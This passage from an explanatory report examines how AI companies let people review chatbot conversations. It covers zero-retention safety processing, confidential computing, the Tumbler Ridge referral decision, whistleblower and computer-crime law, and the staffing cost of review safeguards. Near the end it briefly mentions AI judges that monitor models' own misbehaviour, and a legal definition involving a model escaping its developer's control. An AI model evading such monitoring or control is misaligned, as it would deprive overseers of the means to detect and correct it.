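4. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account. Brantwick can investigate and, if it wants to appeal or explain, send OpenAI the relevant text.

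A reviewer at OpenAI would never see the password, the takeover price or the hospital visits, but they could still learn that Brantwick's account had set off a serious alert. A journalist or a competitor might pay for that information.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By 23 November, its developer documentation listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who had OpenAI's approval and met some technical requirements. It also referred customers to the white paper. The system doesn't cover personal ChatGPT accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

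Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. When its software detects a risk, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, Pogorelec reports. The customer's security team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the checks.

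| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Can the provider's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | Yes, for permitted reasons |
| OpenAI Safety Retention | OpenAI | Yes, if a classifier flags it |
| OpenAI Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | No |
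| Claude Fable and Mythos 5 to 5.2, default | Anthropic or its cloud partner, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Claude with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer, if it chooses this | No, if the customer chooses fully automated review |

OpenAI can impose Private Retention on particular customers for particular models, with written notice. Its August preview mentioned a planned option in which OpenAI would store the text but only the customer would hold the keys. The documentation describes Private Retention as encrypted, with no human review "unless required by applicable law", but doesn't mention customer-held keys. If OpenAI can open the text when a court demands it, then only a rule backed by access controls keeps its staff out at other times, and an insider might get round both.

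OpenAI's exception for images that may show child sexual abuse applies to all these arrangements, because US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. Having a person examine the flagged images is reasonable because it makes false reports less likely, and a false report could bring the police to the home of a parent who had photographed a rash for a doctor. But the exception also means that "zero" retention depends on what a classifier flags, and that a reviewer could see an innocent family photograph.

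### Hardware that shuts out its operators

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. An administrator with enough control over the machine could then copy it. *Confidential computing* uses features of the processor to keep the data unreadable to the machine's operator even while a program is using it.

The user also needs to know which program is running. When the protected program starts, the processor computes the program's hash and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of hashes for approved programs. The device sends the data, encrypted for that machine, only if the signature is valid and the hash is on the list. This check is called *remote attestation*.

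Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple built its servers without the remote login that administrators normally use, and designed them to delete a user's data after replying. It publishes the software for researchers to inspect and records each version in a tamper-evident log. A user's device sends data only to servers running a logged version. Apple also routes requests through another company's relay, so that a corrupt employee can't easily steer one person's data to a compromised machine.

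Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, so that an AI model could summarise messages that Meta cannot read. The system relies on protections built into AMD processors and Nvidia's AI chips. Google followed that November with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. The security company NCC Group examined Google's system and found that timing differences in the relay could, under some conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because many people use the relay at once.

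Physical attacks are a more serious insider risk. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers using Intel's and AMD's protections. The attacker has to connect a device to the server's memory, which a dishonest data-centre technician might be able to do but a hacker in another country can't. Confidential computing therefore needs locked racks and a two-person rule for opening them, measures that the NSA applied inconsistently after Snowden.

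Attestation also establishes only which program ran. If the approved program sends flagged conversations to a reviewer, the hardware protects them only until they are sent. Someone independent has to read the program, and again after every update.

None of the three companies built these systems to investigate misuse. Apple's system deletes everything after each request, which is very good for privacy but makes it impossible to compare one day's requests with the next. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems that remain.

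### Who can check the software's decisions?

The main objection to enforcing rules without reading conversations is that the company can't easily tell when its software is wrong. Suppose the software checks 10 million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, and flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 0.01% of the rest. It would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 innocent ones. If the company suspended every flagged account without looking further, it would punish about 11 innocent customers for each guilty one.

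Anthropic accepts part of this objection in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, agreeing that a person who reviews a flag adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. But many of its customers wanted that person to be one of their own staff, because the law restricts who may see privileged legal material or confidential financial information.

This works well for an honest customer with a security team. Brantwick's staff can find out in minutes whether anyone allowed the agent to use the finance password, whereas a reviewer at an AI company would have to guess from the transcript. If the flag is wrong, Brantwick can send the part of the text that proves it.

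However, customers have to do more under this arrangement. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. Gogia considers the design feasible and thinks verification will be the hard part. A large bank can manage the extra work, but a company of 12 people may have nobody who knows how to interpret a safety alert.

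Letting customers investigate themselves works least well when the customer is the offender. A front company set up to run cyberattacks would report that it found nothing wrong and send OpenAI a few harmless messages to support its appeal. OpenAI could make this harder by signing a numbered hash of each message during processing and having the customer store it with the text. A customer who later altered or left out a message would then have to explain a mismatched hash or a gap in the numbering. The provider can also act on the signal alone, but it would again be suspending accounts on evidence that its staff can't read.

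Missed threats are harder still, because no alert prompts the customer to look. Companies can test the software with invented conversations, though these may not resemble what real offenders write. Another check is to compare the software's results with those of a tool like Clio. When Anthropic compared Clio's groupings with its safety classifiers' decisions, it found that the classifiers had missed some violations in which users asked Claude to translate harmful text. The provider's software has to analyse conversations in bulk to make this comparison, so customers who keep all their text out of its reach make it harder for the provider to find what it misses.

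When customers take over the review, the insider threat moves to their own staff. At Brantwick, the person who opens the flagged transcript may now be someone in the IT department who knows the finance director. That person will know whose hospital visits they are reading about, and may own shares in the company. An AI company's reviewer, who sees only a case number and masked names, might well be the safer reader. Customers who take over this work need the same access limits and audit trails that they would expect of the provider.

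People with personal accounts have no security team to review their conversations, and some decisions about them are too serious to base only on a category and a severity score. OpenAI has human reviewers assess a threat before it contacts the police. It should keep doing so, because police should not be sent to someone's home over a conversation that no person has read.

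## What may a reviewer disclose, and what does the law punish?

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). The leaders decided not to. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school, and then herself.

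Confidentiality protects users from reviewers who gossip, sell what they read or overreact to it. It can also stop a reviewer from giving the police a justified warning.

### What is known about the decision

The Journal's account of the debate comes from unnamed people familiar with it. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered contacting the police and had banned the account. It said the activity did not meet its standard for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT after the ban, but OpenAI says it learned this only after the shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*.

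Seven families sued in April 2026, and 30 people who were present at the shooting filed complaints in September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but can't yet prove it directly.

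OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. His denial concerns who made the decision and why, so it does not contradict the Journal's report that some staff wanted to call the police.

OpenAI has asked the court in California to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province has since sued too.

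Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The attack came eight months after the flag, so the danger may have been credible in June but not imminent. A company that waits until a threat is both credible and imminent will miss people who plan slowly.

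OpenAI also fought in court to keep the conversations sealed, partly by citing British Columbia's privacy law. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release, except the parts about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports her finding that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest, and that the provincial government opposed the sealing. OpenAI had its own reasons to want secrecy, because the lawsuits depend partly on how ChatGPT replied.

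Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting the disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. That finding concerned OpenAI's arguments for sealing, and other courts may still decide that the Act protects chatbot conversations.

### When is disclosure whistleblowing?

A reviewer who thinks their employer is ignoring a danger may be one of very few people who know about it. The company has reasons to stay quiet, since a police report would reveal that its staff read conversations and that its product may have been involved. The people at risk can't object because they never hear about the company's decision. Together, these are the best argument for letting a reviewer go outside the company.

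The best argument against letting any reader call the police alone is that people misjudge conversations, and the more people read one, the more likely it is that somebody will misjudge it. Suppose 12 employees read a harmless conversation, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a real threat. If any of them may call the police alone, the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Now suppose the conversation is dangerous, and each reader has a 50% chance of recognising it.

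| Readers who must want a report | Chance of reporting a harmless conversation | Chance of reporting a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 12 | 46% | Over 99% |
| At least three | 2% | 98% |
| At least six | Under 0.01% | 61% |

With these invented figures, letting each reader act alone would send the police to many innocent people, while waiting for half the group to agree would miss nearly four in ten real threats. Requiring three readers to agree works far better than either. But the calculation assumes that readers judge independently, and colleagues who have already argued about a case don't. Harmless conversations also vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a 2% error rate could lead to many needless police visits. Concern from three readers would therefore be a good reason to give the case to a new decision-maker, but not to send the police automatically.

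Whether a disclosure is misuse also depends on who receives it and how much they receive. A reviewer who reports a threat to the police exposes one user to people who can investigate, while giving the same transcript to a newspaper exposes that user to the public and may not stop the threatened attack.

A reviewer can usually complain about the company without quoting users. The source who told Cox about Project Lily, in which contractors rate real ChatGPT conversations, had a good case for sharing the internal manuals, because many users didn't know that people were reading what they wrote. The case for sharing real prompts is weaker. They were convincing evidence that private details got past OpenAI's filter, but the users hadn't agreed to have their prompts used this way. Redacting the identifying details, or describing the filter's failures without quoting the prompts, would have exposed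 those users less.

It makes more sense to judge a disclosure by whether the person reasonably believed there was a serious danger, and whether they disclosed only what the recipient needed. Selling a transcript fails the second test, even if its contents are true. Motive alone is a poor test, because a contractor with a grudge may be right that a filter is failing, and a well-meaning employee may misread a short story as a plan.

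### What would an internal route need?

Most reviewers who disagree with a decision will want to object inside the company first. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff and contractors do so anonymously. They may also report concerns to an outside authority, including the police, without telling OpenAI, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith. But OpenAI lists leaks to the media and mishandling of user data as misconduct, and doesn't explain whether someone who calls the police may hand over the conversation.

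OpenAI first published the policy in October 2024, before the debate about Van Rootselaar, and expanded it in January 2026. Even the expanded version might not have helped the employees who lost that debate. When someone escalates a concern about AI safety, OpenAI aims to check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. According to the Journal, the leaders had heard the warnings, so OpenAI could have told a dissenting reviewer that the process had worked. OpenAI also advises staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", which is true but would do little to reassure someone who expects a shooting.

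The policy is also too slow for an urgent threat. OpenAI aims to reply to reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns. A reviewer who reads on Friday night about an attack planned for Saturday needs to reach someone who can call the police immediately.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of its 13 recommendations. However, the policy doesn't describe any way to appeal or show how independent the compliance team is from the company's lawyers and executives. In January, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy.

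A company could design a process for escalating threats that addresses these gaps. Each reviewer would record a judgement before hearing anyone else's. If several disagreed with the decision, the case would go to someone who is always on call, has no responsibility for sales or public relations, and can contact the police. If that person decided not to contact the police, they would write down why, so that the case could be reopened if a later message gave reason to. Appeals could go to a board committee. None of this would require more people to read the whole conversation, because the person on call could start with the passages that worried the reviewers.

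Contractors would need to use this route directly. OpenAI asks its outside workforce to report most misconduct to their own employer first, unless it is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. That may be sensible for a dispute between two contractors, but it works badly for a complaint about the project itself, because an outsourcing company risks losing a client by passing the complaint on.

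### Whom does California protect?

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer of the most powerful AI models may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's safety rules. It also may not make them sign a contract that prevents such a report, according to the text published by FindLaw.

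Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell their directors about reports at least every quarter, leaving out any director the report accuses. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly briefings, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

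If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This helps the employee, because an employer can usually find some other reason for dismissing someone. The lawsuit is probably a bigger deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company in the group.

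Van Rootselaar's account would not have counted as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* requires a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A person's plan to shoot people at a school is not on the list, regardless of how many people are in danger.

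California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it protects only reports of legal violations. To be protected, a reviewer who objected to OpenAI's decision would have needed reason to think the company's silence broke a law. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the shooting showed the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Eby called for a single Canadian standard for when AI companies must alert the police. Such a standard would also help reviewers, who could then point to a rule the company had broken.

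SB 53 also leaves out many of the people who read AI conversations:

- **Contractors.** LawAI notes that neither SB 53 nor California's general law covers them, although a full-time contractor on a long engagement might persuade a court to count them as an employee.
- **Outside evaluators.** Someone from an organisation like METR who finds a danger in a company's transcripts has no protection under SB 53 if the company retaliates, for example by ending their access.
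- **Employees in other roles.** "Covered" employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A reviewer of biological weapons cases probably qualifies. An engineer who comes across the same conversation while fixing a fault may not, though they can still report a breach of the law.

Even covered employees have no explicit protection if they go to the press. Luskin (2025) argues in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the high thresholds will discourage people with reasonable concerns and make lawsuits long and expensive. For example, a worried reviewer might have to estimate whether an attack would harm more than 50 people.

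The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would cover current and former contractors as well as employees, and entitle people who suffered retaliation to double back pay. It was still with a Senate committee in June, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The European Union already protects contractors and subcontractors. They may go to the media in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. A contractor in Dublin may therefore be better protected by law than one doing the same work in San Francisco.

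### Confidentiality agreements and the search for leakers

Reviewers should have to sign confidentiality agreements, because the people whose conversations they read can't negotiate with them. But companies can also use these agreements to hide their own mistakes. According to The Information, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, a requirement it dropped in 2024. The Information also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws that included whistleblower protections, arguing that reports could expose trade secrets.

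A reviewer's report might include a raw reasoning trace that a rival would pay for. US law already deals with part of this problem. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law, are immune from liability for revealing it. The immunity also covers contractors, but it doesn't protect anyone's job.

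A good agreement would forbid reviewers from sharing users' conversations and clearly state whom they may still contact about a danger. SB 53 requires developers to remind covered employees of their rights, and contractors need such a reminder at least as much.

OpenAI has reportedly used a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who leak information. When a news story about the company appears, the security team gives the text to the system, which can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system suggests which files or channels contained the information and who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* attributes this to The Information, which cited one unnamed person. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

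If a newspaper published a user's conversation, OpenAI would need to find out how the newspaper got it, and an automated search tool would be faster than questioning everyone. But the tool can't show whether the source was a thief or a whistleblower. It produces a list of people who could have seen the information, most of them innocent, and someone must then read their messages or interview them. It also lets a security team search colleagues' private messages, which creates another insider threat.

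Even staff who use an official channel may worry about being identified. OpenAI says it can't access the data that would reveal who made an anonymous report. LawAI thinks companies could probably identify people who report internally, especially if only covered employees may use the channel. It also notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying. A company could reassure staff by barring its leak investigators from trying to identify anyone who reports to an authority or through an internal channel, and by having someone outside the security team approve each search.

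### When is looking a crime?

In the United States, a reviewer who looks up an ex-partner may not have committed a federal computer crime. The main law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or "exceeds authorized access", a phrase the Supreme Court interpreted in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a number plate in return for money. The request was part of an FBI sting. His job allowed him to use the database, but only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they have a bad reason for opening something they are entitled to open.

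The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of ordinary people, such as an employee who sends a personal email on a work computer against company rules. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but it did not decide whether a written policy can lower the gate or only a technical barrier can.

The access limits described earlier therefore affect who can be prosecuted as well as who can snoop. If every employee can open every transcript, as Ring's staff once could with customers' videos, prosecutors will struggle to use this law against any of them. They have a stronger case when the software opens only assigned transcripts and a reviewer borrows a colleague's login to reach another, because the reviewer has entered a part of the system that was closed to them.

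Prosecutors can still charge misuse after *Van Buren* under laws against fraud, extortion, theft of trade secrets or insider trading, and they won a conviction against Twitter's Ahmad Abouammo for acting as a foreign agent. State law can go further. California, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly take or use computer data without permission. But a reviewer who reads an ex-partner's conversations out of curiosity, and does nothing else, may face only dismissal.

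British law is stricter. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the *controller*, the organisation that decides how and why the data is used. A company that lets reviewers open conversations for safety work has not consented to their looking up former partners. Section 171 makes it an offence to re-identify someone from de-identified data without the controller's consent, which could apply to a reviewer who works out who wrote a redacted conversation.

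| What the reviewer does | Main US computer-crime law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up an ex-partner with a search tool the job provides | Probably no offence | Probably an offence |
| Uses a colleague's login to open a blocked transcript | Probably an offence | Probably an offence |
| Sells a transcript from the queue | Probably no offence, though other laws may apply | Probably an offence |
| Identifies the writer of a redacted conversation | Probably no offence | Possibly an offence |

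The penalty under both British sections is only a fine. For serious cases, prosecutors can turn to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which carries prison sentences. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that it was unauthorised access for an American Express employee to open customer accounts outside those she had permission to open, even though her computer let her open any account. She had permission only for the accounts assigned to her. A reviewer who is supposed to stay within a queue but has a tool that can search everything is in a similar position.

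Under section 170, a person commits no offence if the disclosure was necessary to prevent or detect crime, or was justified in the public interest. A British reviewer who told the police about a planned shooting would have a good defence, but one who gave the same conversation to a newspaper would have to show why the public needed to read it.

### What must the company do?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on companies. A company acting as a data controller must protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, and must ensure that anyone who works for it handles the data only on its instructions. The GDPR doesn't prescribe two-person approval or a tamper-evident log, but a company that let hundreds of people search intimate conversations without recording the searches would find it hard to argue that its measures were appropriate.

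An outsourcing firm that reads conversations for an AI company is usually a *processor*, which handles data on behalf of the AI company, the *controller*. The two need a written contract that binds the readers to confidentiality, lets the controller inspect the processor's work, and requires the processor to delete or return the data when the work ends. The processor can't pass the work to another firm without the controller's authorisation, and any subcontractor must accept the same obligations. In principle, these rules address the confusion that layers of subcontracting can create.

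If a reviewer reads or copies conversations without permission, the company generally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. When the risk to users is high, the company must also tell them. A company that quietly dismissed a snooping reviewer today, as Google did with David Barksdale in 2010, might be breaking the law.

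When companies collect people's data, they must also tell them who will receive it. OpenAI's filter and its removal of usernames don't clearly excuse it from this duty. *EDPS v SRB* (2025), decided by the EU's highest court, concerned an EU agency that sent the consulting firm Deloitte comments labeled with codes instead of names. The court held that the duty to inform depends on what the organization controlling the data knows, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone. Constantin applies this to Project Lily and concludes that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but its rules are very similar to those for companies.

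The court did not settle how clear the notice has to be. The GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients, so OpenAI could argue that "service providers" is enough. A user might reasonably answer that the phrase suggests a hosting company, not a stranger reading their private conversations.

Europeans can also ask about staff access to their data. In a 2023 case about Pankki S, a Finnish bank, the same court held that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his records, though not normally the employees' names. A European with a personal ChatGPT or Claude account could use this ruling to ask for much of what Anthropic's Access Transparency gives business customers. To answer, the company would need a good enough audit trail.

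### The lawsuit over human review

Two ChatGPT users have brought a proposed class action challenging OpenAI's use of outside reviewers in the United States. They allege that the company misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The two users can't represent the others unless a judge certifies the class.

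The allegation closely matches what Cox reported about Project Lily, and a figure in the millions is plausible. If 500 contractors each rated 20 a day, they would rate a million conversations in 100 working days.

Consent is likely to be the harder issue. OpenAI can point to its help pages and opt-out setting, but the users can reply that few people look for either before confiding in a chatbot. They can argue that OpenAI should have asked before letting a contractor read a conversation, without showing that any contractor sold or misused one.

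## Which safeguards still work as the volume of review grows?

AI companies have far more conversations to check than they did a year ago. Some safeguards cost almost the same at 100,000 cases a day as at 1,000, but others need extra staff for every few hundred cases. A company that is falling behind will be tempted to rush or drop the safeguards that need more staff.

### How much is there to read?

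Enforcement figures show how quickly review work can grow. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3% | 11% |

Some of the increase may come from counting more kinds of breaches. For its 2025 figures, Anthropic mentions only breaches of its usage policy, while for 2026 it also mentions breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on where people may use Claude.

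These figures also don't show how many conversations people read. If staff had spent five minutes on each ban in 2026, Anthropic would have needed about 750 people reading for seven hours a day, weekends included. Software probably made most of the decisions, or single investigations led to bans on many accounts.

Appeals are a better clue, because each one is a request for another review. If each took a person five minutes, the 2026 appeals would have occupied about 26 people every day, up from two or three a year earlier. The success rate of appeals was still about 3% in the second half of 2025. It rose later, which could mean that bans had become less accurate or that Anthropic had become more willing to reverse them.

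Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" at OpenAI that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. A woman the article calls Sarah felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also describes the reviewers who handle threats to other people as "a small team".

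Even a much larger team couldn't read everything that might matter. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, Pulitzer Center reported, though the company warned that the estimate was uncertain. More than a million users a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. Spending five minutes on each of those million users would take about 2,400 full-time readers. Hiring that many would be a poor solution even if OpenAI could afford it, because it would expose a million people's conversations about suicide to strangers.

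Overload makes insider threats harder to detect. A reviewer who dismisses a flag on a friend after 20 seconds stands out on a team that usually takes five minutes, but not on one where everybody is rushing. If a team can handle 10,000 cases a day and 11,000 arrive, it will have 30,000 unread cases after a month. A corrupt reviewer can then hide a case by leaving it in the backlog.

Companies have more control over how much they read to improve their models. OpenAI could halve the number of conversations it gives to the Project Lily contractors, whom Cox wrote about, without missing any threats. It might train ChatGPT a little less well, but people would read far fewer private conversations.

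### What does a second look cost?

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 flagged transcripts a day, at five minutes each. The reading would take about 833 hours a day, which is the work of about 119 people on seven-hour days. The table shows how many more people the company would need for three kinds of second check.

| Work | People needed for 10,000 cases a day | People needed for 100,000 cases a day |
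|---|---|---|
| First reading of every case | 119 | 1,190 |
| One-minute approval of every case | 24 more | 238 more |
| Second reading of every case | 119 more | 1,190 more |
| Second reading of the riskiest 5% | 6 more | 60 more |

These are the people at work on a given day. A team that covers weekends would need about 167 employees for the first reading alone, before allowing for holidays and illness.

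The one-minute approval seems to be the least useful safeguard for the staff time it takes. In a minute, an approver can check that the case exists and that the reviewer gave a sensible reason, but can't read the transcript well enough to judge the decision. Software can check the case number with almost no staff time. Rereading the riskiest 5% takes a quarter as many people as the one-minute approvals and gives someone a real chance to notice a bad decision.

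Choosing that 5% is difficult. The company could start with dismissed threats of violence and cases where the reviewer disagreed strongly with the software. A case involving a corrupt reviewer's friend might still be in the other 95%, so the company should also reread some cases at random.

A second reading also exposes private information to another person. If the company rereads all 10,000 cases a day, twice as many people learn each secret. Rereading 5% adds only 500 exposures a day, and masking names and hiding account details would make those less harmful.

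### How do the safeguards change with volume?

The table compares seven safeguards as the number of reviews rises and the company hires more reviewers to keep up.

| Safeguard | Cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, with random assignment of cases | Rises with the number of staff | Improves for any one transcript, but there are more people to bribe |
| Redaction | Rises slowly | Stays the same for each transcript |
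| Second approval of every case | Rises as fast as the number of cases | Falls if approvers hurry |
| Log analysis | Stays low for exact rules; rises for alerts that people must check | Stays strong for exact rules; falls if auditors can't check every alert |
| Random re-review | Can stay fixed | Still measures the error rate, but a fixed sample catches a smaller share of offences |
| Automated triage | Falls for each case | Fewer people read, but those who configure the software gain power |
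| Customer notification | Stays very low | Depends on how many customers check their notices |

Permissions have mixed effects as the review team grows. With 119 reviewers and random assignment, a flagged conversation has a 0.8% chance of reaching any given reviewer. With 1,190 reviewers, the chance is under 0.1%, so a reviewer is even less likely to receive an ex-partner's conversation. But if 1% of reviewers are corrupt, the larger team has about 12 corrupt members and the smaller one about one. A criminal who will buy any conversation therefore has more potential sellers, while a spy who wants one dissident's conversation has to find the reviewer who received it.

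Redaction software can process ten times as many transcripts without ten times as many staff. If it leaves an identifying detail in a third of them, a reviewer who reads 84 a day will see about 28 such transcripts, whatever the size of the team. The total number of these exposures still grows as more reviewers are added.

Second approval depends mostly on whether honest approvers notice bad requests, as the earlier formula showed. An approver who reviews 420 requests a day, one a minute, will probably miss many bad ones. If the company instead requires approval only to reveal a user's identity, which 50 of the 10,000 cases need, an approver can spend ten minutes on each, and the work takes little more than one extra person.

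Exact log rules, such as requiring each view to match an assigned case, take little work to run at any volume. Software that looks for unusual behaviour takes more work as volume grows, because people have to check its false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of proper views, as in the earlier example, checking the 100 or so false alarms from 10,000 views a day would take two or three people. At 100,000 views a day, it would take about 24.

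Random re-review still works at very large volumes because the sample doesn't need to grow with the number of decisions. Suppose auditors reread 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no corrupt dismissals. If one decision in 1,000 were corrupt, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below one in 1,000, provided the auditors would recognise a corrupt dismissal. At five minutes each, rereading the sample takes 250 hours, whether it comes from 300,000 decisions or 3 million.

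A sample of that size is much worse at catching one particular offence. A single corrupt dismissal has a 1% chance of being among 3,000 decisions drawn from 300,000, and a 0.1% chance if they come from 3 million. To keep the chance at 1%, the company would have to reread ten times as many cases. A company can use random checks to find out whether it has a widespread problem, but it needs the targeted second readings to protect people from the most serious bad decisions.

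Notifying customers adds many outside checkers without adding staff. Brantwick could probably investigate every notice if it received three a year. A business that received 300 a week might stop looking at them, so grouping the notices by case and putting the unusual ones first would help. A company that notified people with personal accounts would also have to answer their questions. If 10,000 people received a notice each day and 1% asked for an explanation, replying at ten minutes each would occupy two or three employees.

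### Fewer readers, more powerful configurers

Automated triage reduces the work most. If software correctly closes 80% of the 10,000 flags, people have to read only 2,000. The company then needs 24 reviewers instead of 119, so it has to trust 95 fewer people with private conversations. One more reviewer could check 1% of the cases the software closed.

The method works best when the software has something definite to look for. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse reports, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which finds only known material. Only 193 were in a category covering grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a child, dangers that often can't be recognised without understanding a conversation.

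Language models can also search for less clearly defined problems. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that look for bad behaviour by its models across millions of conversations in several languages. The judges explain what went wrong and how it may have affected the user, and they sometimes find problems that the user seems to have missed. A person who spent five minutes on each conversation would need about 54 working years to read a million.

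The judges' reports also quote the conversations as evidence. An employee could read a transcript's most revealing sentence in a report without opening the transcript, so the reports need the same redaction and access limits as the transcripts. OpenAI paraphrased the example judgements it published.

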